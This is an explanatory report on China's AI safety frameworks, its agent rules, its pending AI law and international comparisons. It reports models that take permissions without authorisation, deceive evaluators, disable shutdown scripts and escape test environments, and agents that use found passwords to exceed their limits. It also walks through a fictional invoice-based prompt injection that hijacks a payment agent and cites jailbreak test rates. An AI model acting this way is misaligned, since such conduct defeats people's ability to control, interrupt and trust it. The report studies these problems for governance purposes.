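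The 2025 version made preventing loss of control a principle. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called this a "major leap", China Daily reported. In his reading, the central aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control, and the risks included a threat to humanity's long-term survival. The CAC published his commentary on its website, which suggests that it took the subject seriously.

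A year later, TC260 revised the same principle, which now begins with agents whose behaviour gets out of control and ends with the goal of keeping AI "always under human control", the phrase Xi had used in July. More importantly, the committee listed some forms of loss of control among the present flaws of models. It warned that, to complete a task, a model may take permissions and resources without authorisation, get round safeguards, deceive its evaluators or refuse instructions. TC260 cited reports of models that disabled a shutdown script and kept working, and of others that got out of isolated test environments.

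None of this requires self-awareness or a wish for power. A model trying to finish a task may treat being switched off as an obstacle, like a missing file. TC260 concluded that such behaviour threatens people's ability to control a system, interrupt it and trust its safety tests.

The preface goes further and describes AI as beginning to improve its own models and algorithms at an accelerating pace. It calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction could exceed people's ability to predict and control them. Developers could lose control in this way even if no system disobeyed an order. If AI systems did most of the research on their successors, people might approve each step and still not understand the result.

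The Chinese term for loss of control, 失控 (*shikong*), covers ordinary failures as well as catastrophic ones. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. It distinguished two meanings. In the first, a system fails to follow its rules or people's wishes. In the second, people lose the ability to operate and manage it. An agent that books the wrong flight is out of control in the first sense, even though its owner can switch it off. The 2026 framework uses the word for both ordinary agent failures and threats to humanity, so how often it appears is a poor guide to how much TC260 worries about catastrophe.

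### Why released weights are hard to recall

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models without the developers' help. In 2026, TC260 identified two safety problems with this: users can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy.

Suppose the developer of Heron, the fictional chatbot in the section on generated content, has released its weights, and 40,000 people have downloaded them. The developer then discovers that a certain prompt makes Heron explain how to attack a water company's computers. It can install a new version on its own servers for everyone that afternoon, but it can only publish a new file for people who downloaded the weights and ask them to use it. If 90 per cent do so, 4,000 copies still have the flaw, and anyone who wants to misuse Heron has a good reason to keep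 one. Other developers may also have built new models from the old weights and given them different names.

Unlike a carmaker, which can look up who owns a faulty car, Heron's developer may not know who has its model. If a website deletes the original file, the copies remain.

Safeguards outside the model cause a further problem, because people who download the weights do not automatically get them. DeepSeek published safety results for its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025. It rated the model's safety as moderate on its own and much better with the company's separate risk-control system. DeepSeek advised people who download the weights to add a comparable system, but it cannot make them do so.

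TC260 criticised closed models because one company designs the safeguards, outsiders can hardly audit them and users cannot adapt them. It also objected to countries cutting off others' supply of chips, software and services. Open weights help with that problem because a foreign supplier cannot switch off a model that runs on a Chinese company's own computers. They give users more control and the country more independence, but make it harder for the developer to correct a mistake.

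The best time to act on a dangerous ability is therefore before a model's release. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, admitted in 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still needs regular professional tests for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and how well guardrails work. These gaps matter most for models that nobody can withdraw after release.

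### The 2026 opinions on agents

The three government bodies issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents* on 8 May 2026, partly to carry out the AI Plus programme. They wanted agents to be used in factories, hospitals, courts and government offices, and made safety a "bottom line" for that expansion.

As translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the document's provisions on product principles, security and governance set no start date and no fines. They use verbs such as "explore", "study" and "encourage", and call for officials to speed up research into policies and regulations for agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) also treats the opinions as guidelines. Some secondary accounts describe the document as enforceable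 from 15 July 2026, which the text does not support. The mistake may come from the measures on human-like services, which are binding and took effect on that date. An agent that also acts as a companion may have to follow those measures.

The sixth of the opinions' numbered points concerns who decides. It calls for clear boundaries between three groups of decisions:

- decisions that only the user may make
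- decisions that the agent may make with the user's authorisation
- decisions that the agent may make by itself

Users should know what an agent does on its own and have the final say over it, and the agent should not exceed its authorisation. This is more precise than the general promise of human control because it specifies that the user should have that control. But the three bodies did not assign any actions to the groups. Deleting a file might belong in any of them, depending on whether the file is a temporary copy or a company's accounts.

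The passage on stopping an agent comes earlier, under technology. The Chinese text, printed with an English version by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese affairs, calls for a better ability to discover an agent's non-compliant (非合规) actions, intervene, block them and recover from them (发现、干预、阻断、恢复). "Non-compliant" could cover a forbidden political statement as well as a mistaken payment. The passage calls for research into better tools but does not require every agent to have an off switch.

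The opinions plan stricter treatment for sensitive fields, where the CAC and the field's regulator are to decide where agents may work and can use filing, testing and product recalls in accordance with other laws and standards. For entertainment and office work, the opinions rely on companies' own assessments, reports, platform rules and industry self-discipline. This lighter treatment is reasonable for a scheduling tool, which hardly needs the same checks as an agent that controls a power station, but it is weak for office agents that may have access to email, customer records and the company's bank account.

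The opinions also serve state control. They call for agents to follow "mainstream societal values" and propose a platform where agents would have digital identities and developers would register information about them. Such a register could help banks recognise fake agents and investigators find the owners of harmful ones. It could also show the authorities who runs which agents. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* points out that, about two weeks before the opinions, the state had blocked a foreign takeover of the agent company Manus. The state evidently saw ownership of the technology as part of keeping it controllable.

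Some binding control over agents may come through phones. People's Daily Online reported in November 2026 that MIIT had brought pre-installed agents into its network-access management for devices (*手机里预装的智能体，要“持证上岗”了*). Phone makers need network-access approval to sell a device for use on Chinese networks, so the ministry has leverage over them similar to what it has over carmakers. Agents that users install later would not face the same check.

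### An agent pays an invoice

Ren, a fictional furniture maker, has an agent that handles her invoices. A timber supplier emails her a bill for 18,600 yuan. The opinions leave the details open, but she could divide the decisions like this:

| Action | Who decides | Ren's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice and compare it with the order | Agent | Keep a record |
| Pay a known supplier's saved account | Agent, with authorisation | Up to 20,000 yuan a day in total |
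| Pay above the limit | Agent, after Ren approves the payment | Ask each time |
| Change a supplier's account or raise the limit | Ren | The agent may only suggest it |

The invoice matches the order and the saved account, so the agent pays it and tells Ren. It can spend another 1,400 yuan that day without asking. The daily total matters because a limit of 20,000 yuan per payment would have let the agent split a 30,000-yuan bill into two payments of 15,000.

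Now suppose a criminal has altered the invoice to give a new bank account and added hidden text stating that Ren has already approved the change. The agent accepts the false instruction. TC260's framework calls this kind of attack goal hijacking.

The four abilities in the opinions would work as follows. A checking program discovers that the account differs from the saved one. It intervenes by pausing the task and asking Ren. If the agent tries to pay anyway, the payment system blocks the transfer because the account is not on her list. If the money has already gone, Ren asks her bank to recover it.

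The block must not depend on the agent's own judgement, since the hidden text has already misled it. 虎嗅网's commentary recommends a separate "action control layer" that checks an agent's identity and permissions every time it tries to use a tool. It also proposes that when one agent delegates to another, the second should never receive more authority than the first. For example, if Ren's agent asks another to make the payment, the second agent could be allowed to pay only 18,600 yuan, only to this supplier and only this evening.

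Recovery is the least certain step, because the criminal may withdraw the money within minutes. Ren's final say has little practical value by then, much like the Xiaomi driver's control in the last seconds before the barrier. A two-hour delay on every payment to a new account would give her time to use her final say. But the delay would make the agent less convenient, so a company competing on speed may prefer to leave it out. If the money is lost, the liability rules determine who bears the loss.

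Agents can be dangerous even when their suppliers are honest. People's Daily Online also described a 6 November warning from the China Industrial Internet Research Institute that an agent may find a more powerful password or permission and use it to finish a task without asking the user, leaving no record of any approval. If Ren's agent found her own banking password and used it, the bank's records would show only that Ren had logged in. The agent would have bypassed her limits, and its actions would lack the traceability that Chinese plans have promised since 2017.

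Some Chinese lawyers think that Ren's permission is not enough, and that an agent also needs permission from each platform it enters, such as her accounting service. 冀 (2026), in *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算*, objects that under this "double authorisation" a user could lawfully press a button but an agent could not lawfully press it for her. The requirement comes from court decisions on unfair competition, and 冀 finds no general basis for it in legislation. Platforms also have a legitimate worry, because thousands of agents acting at once could overwhelm their fraud controls. The opinions give the user the final say over the agent but do not settle whether the platform must also give permission.

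### What developers publish, and what testers found

Chinese developers have made several joint promises. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. In early 2025, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety & Development Association, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI. In November 2026, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent, Ant, Alibaba and Douyin, launched a self-discipline pact on agents at the internet conference in Wuzhen, Science and Technology Daily reported. The pact covers trust between agents and the systems that connect them.

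A frontier risk policy is more demanding than a pledge because the developer must state which abilities would be too dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if a model has them. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published one with Concordia AI in July 2025. The policy used "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for risks the laboratory considered intolerable.

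The laboratory also published test results. None of the models it tested had crossed a red line or the yellow line for cyberattacks, but it could not rule out that most of them had crossed the yellow lines for biological and chemical risks. These results came from a laboratory with its own risk policy and don't include the stronger models released since. Still, the tests measured dangerous abilities, which the standard for launching a chatbot hardly covers.

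Outside tests in 2025 found that DeepSeek's models had weak protection against misuse. In September, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it used as a reference. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The centre's findings call for some caution because it belongs to a government that competes with China in AI, but others can download the model and repeat the test.

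A Chinese source supports part of this finding. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The think tank has no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults of Chinese models. The two sets of tests covered different models and risks, but together they suggest that the pledges had not yet produced reliable safeguards.

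In January 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026) wrote in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* that defences for AI were still at an exploratory stage and that safety testing was becoming harder. The institute has a stake in this assessment because it tests AI products and helped launch the pact on agents.

### Concern without duties

The frameworks are good evidence that Chinese officials take catastrophic risk seriously. TC260 first mentioned loss of control as a future possibility, then addressed it in a principle, and later described specific behaviour in existing models. In 2026 it called for work on shared principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. Officials who cared only about politically sensitive content would have had little reason to write about shutdown scripts or AI that improves itself.

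However, the same chapter of the framework makes innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). Other official work gives catastrophic risk only modest priority. The think tank that tested coding models ranked loss of control over very advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term. A standards body's guidelines for AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. This brevity is hard to explain by the guidelines' scope, since emergency response is one of the systems that Xi has repeatedly asked for.

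Geopolitechs reported in its article on the opinions that many Chinese experts think warnings about runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions. People can limit an agent's computing power, spending and access, and can shut it down. The argument is sound for Ren's workshop, where a bank can enforce the limit. It is weaker for a model that can get around its limits, an ability TC260 listed among the faults of current models four months after the opinions came out. The limits also have to be compulsory for the companies least inclined to set them.

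Geopolitechs summed up the Chinese approach to agents as "deploy first, govern along the way". That can work when failures are small and people can correct each one before the next. It works poorly for open-weight models, because a developer cannot withdraw released weights after a mistake. The frameworks' advice could become binding fairly quickly, as TC260's work on labels did, but regulators would have to decide which dangerous abilities to test for, what result should stop a release, and who must report an incident.

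They would also need to apply to models at an earlier stage than the 2023 measures on generative AI, which cover only public services. If AI began to improve itself faster than people could follow, as TC260's preface warns, it would probably happen first inside a developer's laboratory, before the company had any service to file.

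## The general AI law that has not yet been passed

Ministries wrote nearly all of China's specific AI rules, and a ministry's rank limits what its rules can do. A ministry may not give companies new duties without a basis in a law or a State Council document. A 2021 State Council notice also caps the fines that ministries can set on their own at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan if a violation affects life and health or financial security and causes harm. The maximum fines for recommendation algorithms and AI companions equal these caps, so their small size does not prove that the CAC wanted to be lenient.

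A law from the NPC Standing Committee could set much higher fines. It could also cover models that developers train and use internally, which the 2023 measures on generative AI exempt. In early December 2026 China still had no such law, and the government had not published a draft.

### What existing laws already require

In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), said that the Civil Code and the Criminal Law currently provide a general framework, and that laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information add more specific rules. The table gives examples of duties that matter for AI.

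| Law | Example of a duty | Highest penalty for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law, 2021 | Make automated decisions transparent and fair; explain decisions that greatly affect a person, who may refuse those made only by a machine | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover |
| Data Security Law, 2021 | Regularly assess the risks of handling "important" data | 10 million yuan |
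| Cybersecurity Law, 2016, amended 2025 | Protect networks from attack and respond to incidents | 10 million yuan |
| Civil Code, in force 2021 | Do not use technology to fake a person's likeness; pay for harm caused by fault or by a defective product | Damages, with no fixed limit |

In July 2022 the CAC used the first three of these laws to fine the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan for mishandling data, about 80,000 times the usual maximum fine under a ministry's own rules.

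The personal information law also gives individuals some control over AI. If a computer rejects someone's loan application, they can ask for an explanation and refuse to accept a decision made without human involvement. But the law applies only where a company handles personal information. A model may help a user break into a power company's network without handling any, and no law in the table requires developers to test for that ability before release.

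### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

The Standing Committee added AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the new Article 20 took effect on 1 January 2026. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law in Cybersecurity* (Zou Xuegeng, 2026) quotes the article's main paragraph, under which the state supports research on AI theory and algorithms, promotes training data and computing power, improves ethical norms, strengthens "risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision", and promotes the use of AI.

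The article covers only what the state does, so a company cannot violate it by releasing an untested model. It would also be hard for officials to violate, because it sets no deadline and does not define a risk assessment.

Zou, who teaches law at the China University of Political Science and Law, values the article mainly for confirming in law a principle that ministry rules on deepfakes and chatbots already followed, which is to give equal weight to development and security. Zhi went further and told Legal Daily that the article provides a solid legal basis for trustworthy, reliable and controllable AI. This is true in the limited sense that the CAC could cite the article when it writes new rules on risk assessment, which would help it meet the requirement that ministry rules be based on a higher law. Until it issues such rules, developers have the same duties as before.

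Under the 2017 plan, China was to have an initial system of AI laws by 2025. Article 20 passed two months before that deadline and took effect a day after it.

### In and out of the legislative plans

The State Council's yearly legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed an AI law among the drafts it was preparing for the Standing Committee, but its 2025 plan did not. Members of the NPC had also proposed such a law. Changhao Wei's newsletter *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* lists it among the recurring proposals on which the previous year's committee reports had given no meaningful news.

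In early 2026, the legislature and the justice minister, He Rong, promised research on AI legislation but not a bill. In its March work report, the Standing Committee promised to "strengthen research on legislation" in AI and other fields, according to China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026). Three days later, He said China would accelerate this research, as Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reported.

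Both bodies published their legislative plans on 11 May. The preface to the State Council's plan, translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), mentions accelerating "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence". But the plan lists no AI law among the 14 bills due for submission or the 28 in preparation. It names a drafting body for each of the 14, so the omission also leaves it unclear which ministry is writing the AI law. One bill in preparation, a revision of the Product Quality Law, could still affect AI if it covers products that develop faults through software updates.

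The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), its legislative plan for the year, lists 15 bills for further review and 19 for a first reading. AI is in a lower category of preparatory projects, which officials should research and draft without delay and which the committee will review "as circumstances allow" (视情安排审议). In that category, the plan names 22 laws by title but lists the "healthy development of AI" only as a subject for legislation. The revised traffic law, by contrast, was on the list for a first reading and received one in August. The committee can still move faster, since it can add bills on new technology or national security when the Party leadership's decisions require them.

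The language became firmer in the summer. In late May a vice-minister of justice, Wu Zeng, still spoke of speeding up study of the legislation as well as progress on it, according to Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*. On 31 July the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised to speed up the legislative process for an "AI law" (人工智能法) and said he wanted a "dynamic balance" between development and safety, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). Jiang also said that people must lead AI's development and that the government would respond to its effects on jobs and incomes, Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reported. In October the Party's cyberspace commission listed AI among several fields for "basic legislation" in its plan for digital development up to 2030, according to Beijing News (2026).

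The fullest recent statement came on 3 November from Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC department for innovation and high technology. According to Caixin, Wang said officials would review China's experience of governing AI and speed up a "basic, comprehensive" law. They would also speed up laws on important uses of AI and on the resources that all AI needs, such as data, computing power and algorithms. Wang promised safety standards and ethical codes for the whole life of an AI system.

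Much of this repeats the preface to the State Council's May plan, which mentioned data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. The promise about a system's whole life, an idea also found in the Five-Year Plan, could add the most to safety. However, Wang attached it to standards and ethical codes, which companies would have to follow only if the government made the standards mandatory or wrote the requirements into law.

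### No official date for the law

Neither Wang nor the other officials gave a date. The year 2027 comes from commentary. The translator David Cowhig, for example, wrote in *PRC National People's Congress Gathers Inputs for 2027 AI Law Draft* (2026) that the legislature would discuss the law in 2027 and pass it then or in 2028. Cowhig cited no official announcement. He had consulted ChatGPT, but his question already stated that the legislature would pass the law the following year, so the answer is poor evidence for the date.

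The Standing Committee's 2027 plan should show whether AI has moved up to the list of first readings. Committee leaders approved the 2026 plan in principle on 24 December 2025, revised it the following April and published it in May. If they keep to the same schedule, the 2027 plan will be public in spring 2027. A draft law could still change substantially after its first reading.

The Party's reform document, which sets a deadline of 2029, and the Five-Year Plan, which ends in 2030, both call for better oversight of AI. The government could provide that oversight through ministry rules, without passing a general law by either date.

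### What the scholars would put in it

Chinese legal scholars have published several complete drafts of the law. The best known are the Model Law, from a group led by Zhou Hui at CASS, and a draft that other scholars released in March 2024, available in English as AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024). Nanjing University and Zhejiang University have also written drafts. None has official status, and the government may ignore them all.

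The table compares the Model Law, as it stood in its 2023 and 2024 versions, with the scholars' draft.

| Subject | Model Law | Scholars' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | A licence for AI on a "negative list"; filing for other AI | Providers tell users about their licence or filing |
| What gets stricter treatment | Products and services on the negative list | "Critical AI", including AI in critical infrastructure and foundation models above a certain scale |
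| Open-source AI | No liability for free code modules if the developer explains their functions and risks | State support; agreements divide responsibility |
| Regulator | A national AI office | "Main oversight departments" for AI |

Under the Model Law, a company would need permission before launching a product on the negative list of risky products, and the regulator could refuse. Today the owner of a recommendation algorithm can launch it and file afterwards. How much the change improved safety would depend on what the list covered. A list based only on sensitive uses, such as medical diagnosis, and not on what models can do, would miss a general model that can carry out cyberattacks.

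The scholars' draft regulates internal development more than the present rules do. It applies to developing AI as well as providing and using it, so a laboratory could have duties before it has any customers. Developers would have to assess and explain safety risks and set up human supervision.

The same draft gives control to several parties. Individuals could refuse a decision made only by AI and have it made again with a person involved. Provincial and national authorities could appoint someone else to run a computing centre that faced serious risks. Research on key technologies would follow the principle of independent control (自主可控), the long-standing aim of relying less on foreign suppliers. These measures do not conflict, but a company could satisfy the last one by buying Chinese chips without giving individuals any more control over AI decisions.

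The scholars' draft would make developers, providers and users liable for their own activities, and it encourages developers and providers to take out insurance. It would let developers train a model on copyrighted works without permission or payment if they clearly marked the source, the new use differed from the original one, and it did not unreasonably harm the copyright owner. The Supreme People's Court left that issue open in 2026. However, the court's exemption for open-source code closely resembles the one in the Model Law, which suggests that a scholars' draft can influence the courts before the legislature acts.

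Zhejiang University's second version, released on 7 November 2026, concentrates on AI agents. Cowhig translated a Cover News report on it. Under the draft, users must be able to set an agent's purpose, powers and time limit, and decide whether it may pass work to another agent. They can suspend or withdraw this authority. The agent may not widen its powers by reinterpreting the task or calling on another tool. Li Wenlong, who wrote the draft, gave the example that asking an agent to compare prices at two restaurants does not allow it to order or pay.

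This is much more precise than the government's May opinions on agents. It would also make it unlawful for the invoice agent to use a banking password it had found.

### One law or more narrow rules

Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, argues in the Legal Daily interview for a broad framework. He wants the law to establish which social values the whole industry must consider, who decides each kind of issue, and by what procedure. This would address a weakness in the current system, where regulators' responsibilities can overlap. A talking companion built into a car concerns the CAC as a companion and MIIT as part of the car, and a general law could specify which agency leads when a fault in the conversation distracts the driver.

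A single authority, such as the Model Law's national AI office, would go further. It could bring together specialists who now work for different ministries, and companies would know whom to notify after an accident. But it would have to take powers from the CAC and from ministries that know their industries well, and it would still need those ministries' expertise, such as MIIT's engineers to assess a car's brakes.

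Zhi prefers to continue with narrow rules and pass a comprehensive law when conditions are right. He argues that industries differ too much for one set of detailed duties, so such a law could become a collection of empty principles. Narrow rules can deal with a specific problem quickly, while court cases and local experiments show what works.

The record on speed supports him. The CAC took less than four months to turn its draft on AI companions into final measures, whereas the Cybersecurity Law went almost nine years before its first amendment. At a meeting on 29 June, the State Council called for a safety system that adapts to change and treats risks by grade and category, according to Xinhua's *国务院常务会议部署人工智能发展有关工作* (2026). A law that set a fixed threshold for computing power, for example, could soon be out of date as developers learn to train strong models with less.

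Zhi's test for when to pass the law is less convincing. He wants legislators first to understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how well existing rules work. AI changes so quickly that someone could always argue that legislators do not yet understand it well enough. Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, was more modest, telling Global Times (2026) that the problem is a worldwide difficulty and requires a balance between regulating AI and safeguarding it.

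Zhi also wants legislators to put innovation first and give companies room to experiment and make mistakes. That concern is less compelling than it was in 2017, when the industry was small. China's core AI industry exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's report on the June meeting. Small developers could still struggle with the cost of a licence, but a law can exempt them or set lighter requirements for them.

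The two camps are closer than they look. Even Zhi wants to raise the rules on filing, transparency and security assessment to a higher legal rank within three to five years, so that regulators can enforce them better. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) obscures this by translating the rules' present rank, 规章, as "administrative regulations", which the State Council issues. Here 规章 means the ministries' own rules, whose fines are capped. The English version also runs the two experts' answers together, so readers cannot tell that Zhi argued for narrow rules and Dai for a broad framework.

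On 26 November the National Data Administration published draft opinions with 12 measures on data for AI, covering ownership, payment, lawful training and responsibility when data is transferred, according to Xinhua's *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展* (2026). Because these are opinions, they would not create fines.

A general law would probably leave many details to ministries. Its value for safety would depend on whether it gave them the power to demand tests of dangerous abilities and stop a release. Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years are data and computing resources, stronger filing and assessment rules, liability, and international cooperation. They include neither that power nor loss of control.

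## How the Chinese plans compare with those of other countries

Like the United States, China has no general AI law, while the European Union and South Korea each have one. Governments use plans to promise rules and laws to set them, so the fairest comparison is between plans from the same period, followed by the laws each government has added.

### The strategies of 2016 to 2018

The Obama administration published two documents in October 2016, nine months before the Chinese plan. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* made 23 recommendations, most of them to federal agencies. The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* set seven priorities for federal research, including safety and security. Three European strategies followed in March and April 2018. President Emmanuel Macron based France's on *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*,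 a report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, and the British government agreed an *AI Sector Deal* with industry.

| | China | United States | EU | United Kingdom | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binds officials | Advice to agencies | Policy paper | Deal with industry | Expert report, then presidential strategy |
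| Harms named | Jobs, privacy, law and ethics, international norms | Accidents, bias, jobs, weapons | Jobs, bias, unsafe products | Few; mainly misuse of data | Discrimination, opacity, jobs, energy use |
| Assessment before release | Certification encouraged | No general duty | No new duty | No new duty | Report proposed checks for discrimination |
| Loss of control | "Robot alienation", undefined | Research topic | Not a theme | Not a theme | Not a theme |
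| Supply chains | Weakness in high-end chips | Not a theme | European computing and data | Not a theme | Dependence on foreign platforms |
| Limits on the state's own use | None; promotes surveillance | Extra care with decisions about individuals | In separate data law | In separate data law | In separate law on public algorithms |

None of these documents put duties on companies. The Chinese State Council's plan was the most ambitious about legislation, because it alone set staged goals for laws, running to 2030. The European Commission set much shorter deadlines for guidance on ethics and product liability.

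The American research plan dealt with loss of control far more directly than the Chinese one. It warned that AI systems might eventually rewrite large parts of their own software, and called for research on how to confine a system during tests and check that it still followed its designers' goals. But the other American document concluded that long-term fears about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy, because experts thought such systems were decades away.

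A likely reason for this difference is that most research on AI safety was then American or British. Ding found little Chinese involvement in that research in 2017. Science officials led the drafting in both countries, so the drafters' jobs do not explain the difference.

The European governments had stronger limits on officials, mainly in laws separate from their AI plans. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, restricts important decisions made solely by machines and covers many public bodies as well as companies. A French law of 2016 requires officials to tell people when an algorithm has contributed to a decision about them. The American report asked agencies to check that such systems were fair and effective, and called for a government-wide policy on autonomous weapons. The Chinese plan has no comparable provisions.

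### The latest strategies

The newest Chinese documents are the 15th Five-Year Plan and the AI Plus opinions. Their nearest American counterpart is *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025. It proposes more than 90 federal actions. The EU published its AI Continent Action Plan in April 2025 and also has the AI Act. The British government published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* in January 2025.

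Japan passed an AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and in December its cabinet adopted a basic plan under the act. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. India chose not to write a new law and issued *AI Governance Guidelines* in November 2025.

The first table covers legal force, harms and assessment.

| Document | Legal force | Harms named | Assessment before release |
|---|---|---|---|
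| China, 15th Five-Year Plan | Binds officials, not companies | Data abuse, privacy breaches, deepfakes, job losses | Strengthen the existing system |
| China, AI Plus opinions | Directs officials | Opaque models, false statements, biased algorithms | Improve assessment and filing |
| US, AI Action Plan | Directs federal agencies | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, deepfakes in court | Government tests by agreement |
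| EU, action plan and AI Act | Plan not binding; the act is law | Harm to health, safety and rights; large-scale risks from powerful models | Compulsory for the most powerful models; for high-risk systems from December 2027 |
| UK, AI Opportunities Action Plan | Government policy | Leaves most to existing regulators | Government tests by agreement |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act and basic plan | Law without penalties | Crime, leaked personal data, copyright infringement | No general duty |
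| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Law with small fines | Harm to life, safety and basic rights; deepfakes | Risk management for "high-impact" AI and very large models |
| India, AI Governance Guidelines | Not binding | Malicious use, bias, opacity, threats to national security | Voluntary |

The second table covers control, supply chains and government use.

| Document | Loss of control | Security and supply chains | Limits on the state's own use |
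|---|---|---|---|
| China, 15th Five-Year Plan | Not mentioned | Self-reliance in AI inputs | None specific to AI; promotes AI for policing |
| China, AI Plus opinions | Not named | Chinese chips and software | None specific to AI; promotes AI in government |
| US, AI Action Plan | Research on controlling AI | Export controls; sales of American technology abroad | Separate policy requires tests and human oversight for high-impact uses |
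| EU, action plan and AI Act | In the code of practice for the most powerful models | More European computing power | Bans some uses; exempts defence and national security |
| UK, AI Opportunities Action Plan | Government institute studies it | "Sovereign" computing and British AI companies | Departments publish records of some algorithms |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act and basic plan | In the Paris Call, which Japan signed | Domestic development | Guidelines for buying and using generative AI |
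| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Not named | Support for domestic industry and data centres | Agencies favour assessed products; defence and security exempt |
| India, AI Governance Guidelines | Named as a risk | Public computing and Indian models | Government may exempt its agencies from privacy law |

Like the Chinese plans, those of other countries have weak legal force. Every government in the tables wants faster adoption, and none uses a plan to punish companies. South Korea's law sets a maximum fine of 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars), which is less than a Chinese ministry can impose when a violation endangers life and causes harm. The South Korean government also promised not to fine anyone for at least a year. In 2024, the British Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced a bill on them by the end of 2025.

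Policy on loss of control does not closely follow public debate. CNA reported that American debate focuses on whether advanced AI could threaten humanity, while Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Yet the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in US federal policy from safety, such as aligning AI with human values, towards security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. The Chinese plans hardly mention loss of control either, but TC260's voluntary framework covers it in detail.

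American officials have also started to use the word "controllable". In June 2026, President Trump directed national security agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", the Congressional Research Service reports. The agency using the system is evidently meant to control it, so the American phrase is clearer than the Chinese one about who should have control. The directive applies only to the government's own systems.

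China and the United States both see foreign technology as a security problem, but China wants to stop depending on American chips, while the United States, which already leads in chips, wants other countries to depend on its products. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) aims to ensure that American AI technologies, standards and governance models "are adopted worldwide". A third country that bought the whole American package would make its own AI less controllable in the Chinese sense, which here means independent of foreign technology. This helps explain why Britain, India and South Korea now also want domestic computing power and models.

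The sharpest contrast is in the state's own use of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices. Several of the bans apply to governments, including those on social scoring, predicting that a particular person will commit a crime, and live biometric identification by police in public places. China's 2017 plan promoted a social credit system and biometric policing. The European bans have exceptions, though. Police may use live identification to look for a missing child or prevent a terrorist attack, for example, and the act does not apply to military or national security uses. China's personal information law covers state bodies, but it lets them handle data where their legal duties require it.

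### The EU's postponed deadlines

The EU has the broadest law, but some of its most demanding parts do not yet apply. The European Parliament voted to amend the AI Act on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

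| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent; marking of generated content by services already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, exams and credit scoring |
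| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The EU AI Act's requirement to tell people that they are dealing with AI took effect on schedule in August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The EU delayed the rules for high-risk uses by 16 months.

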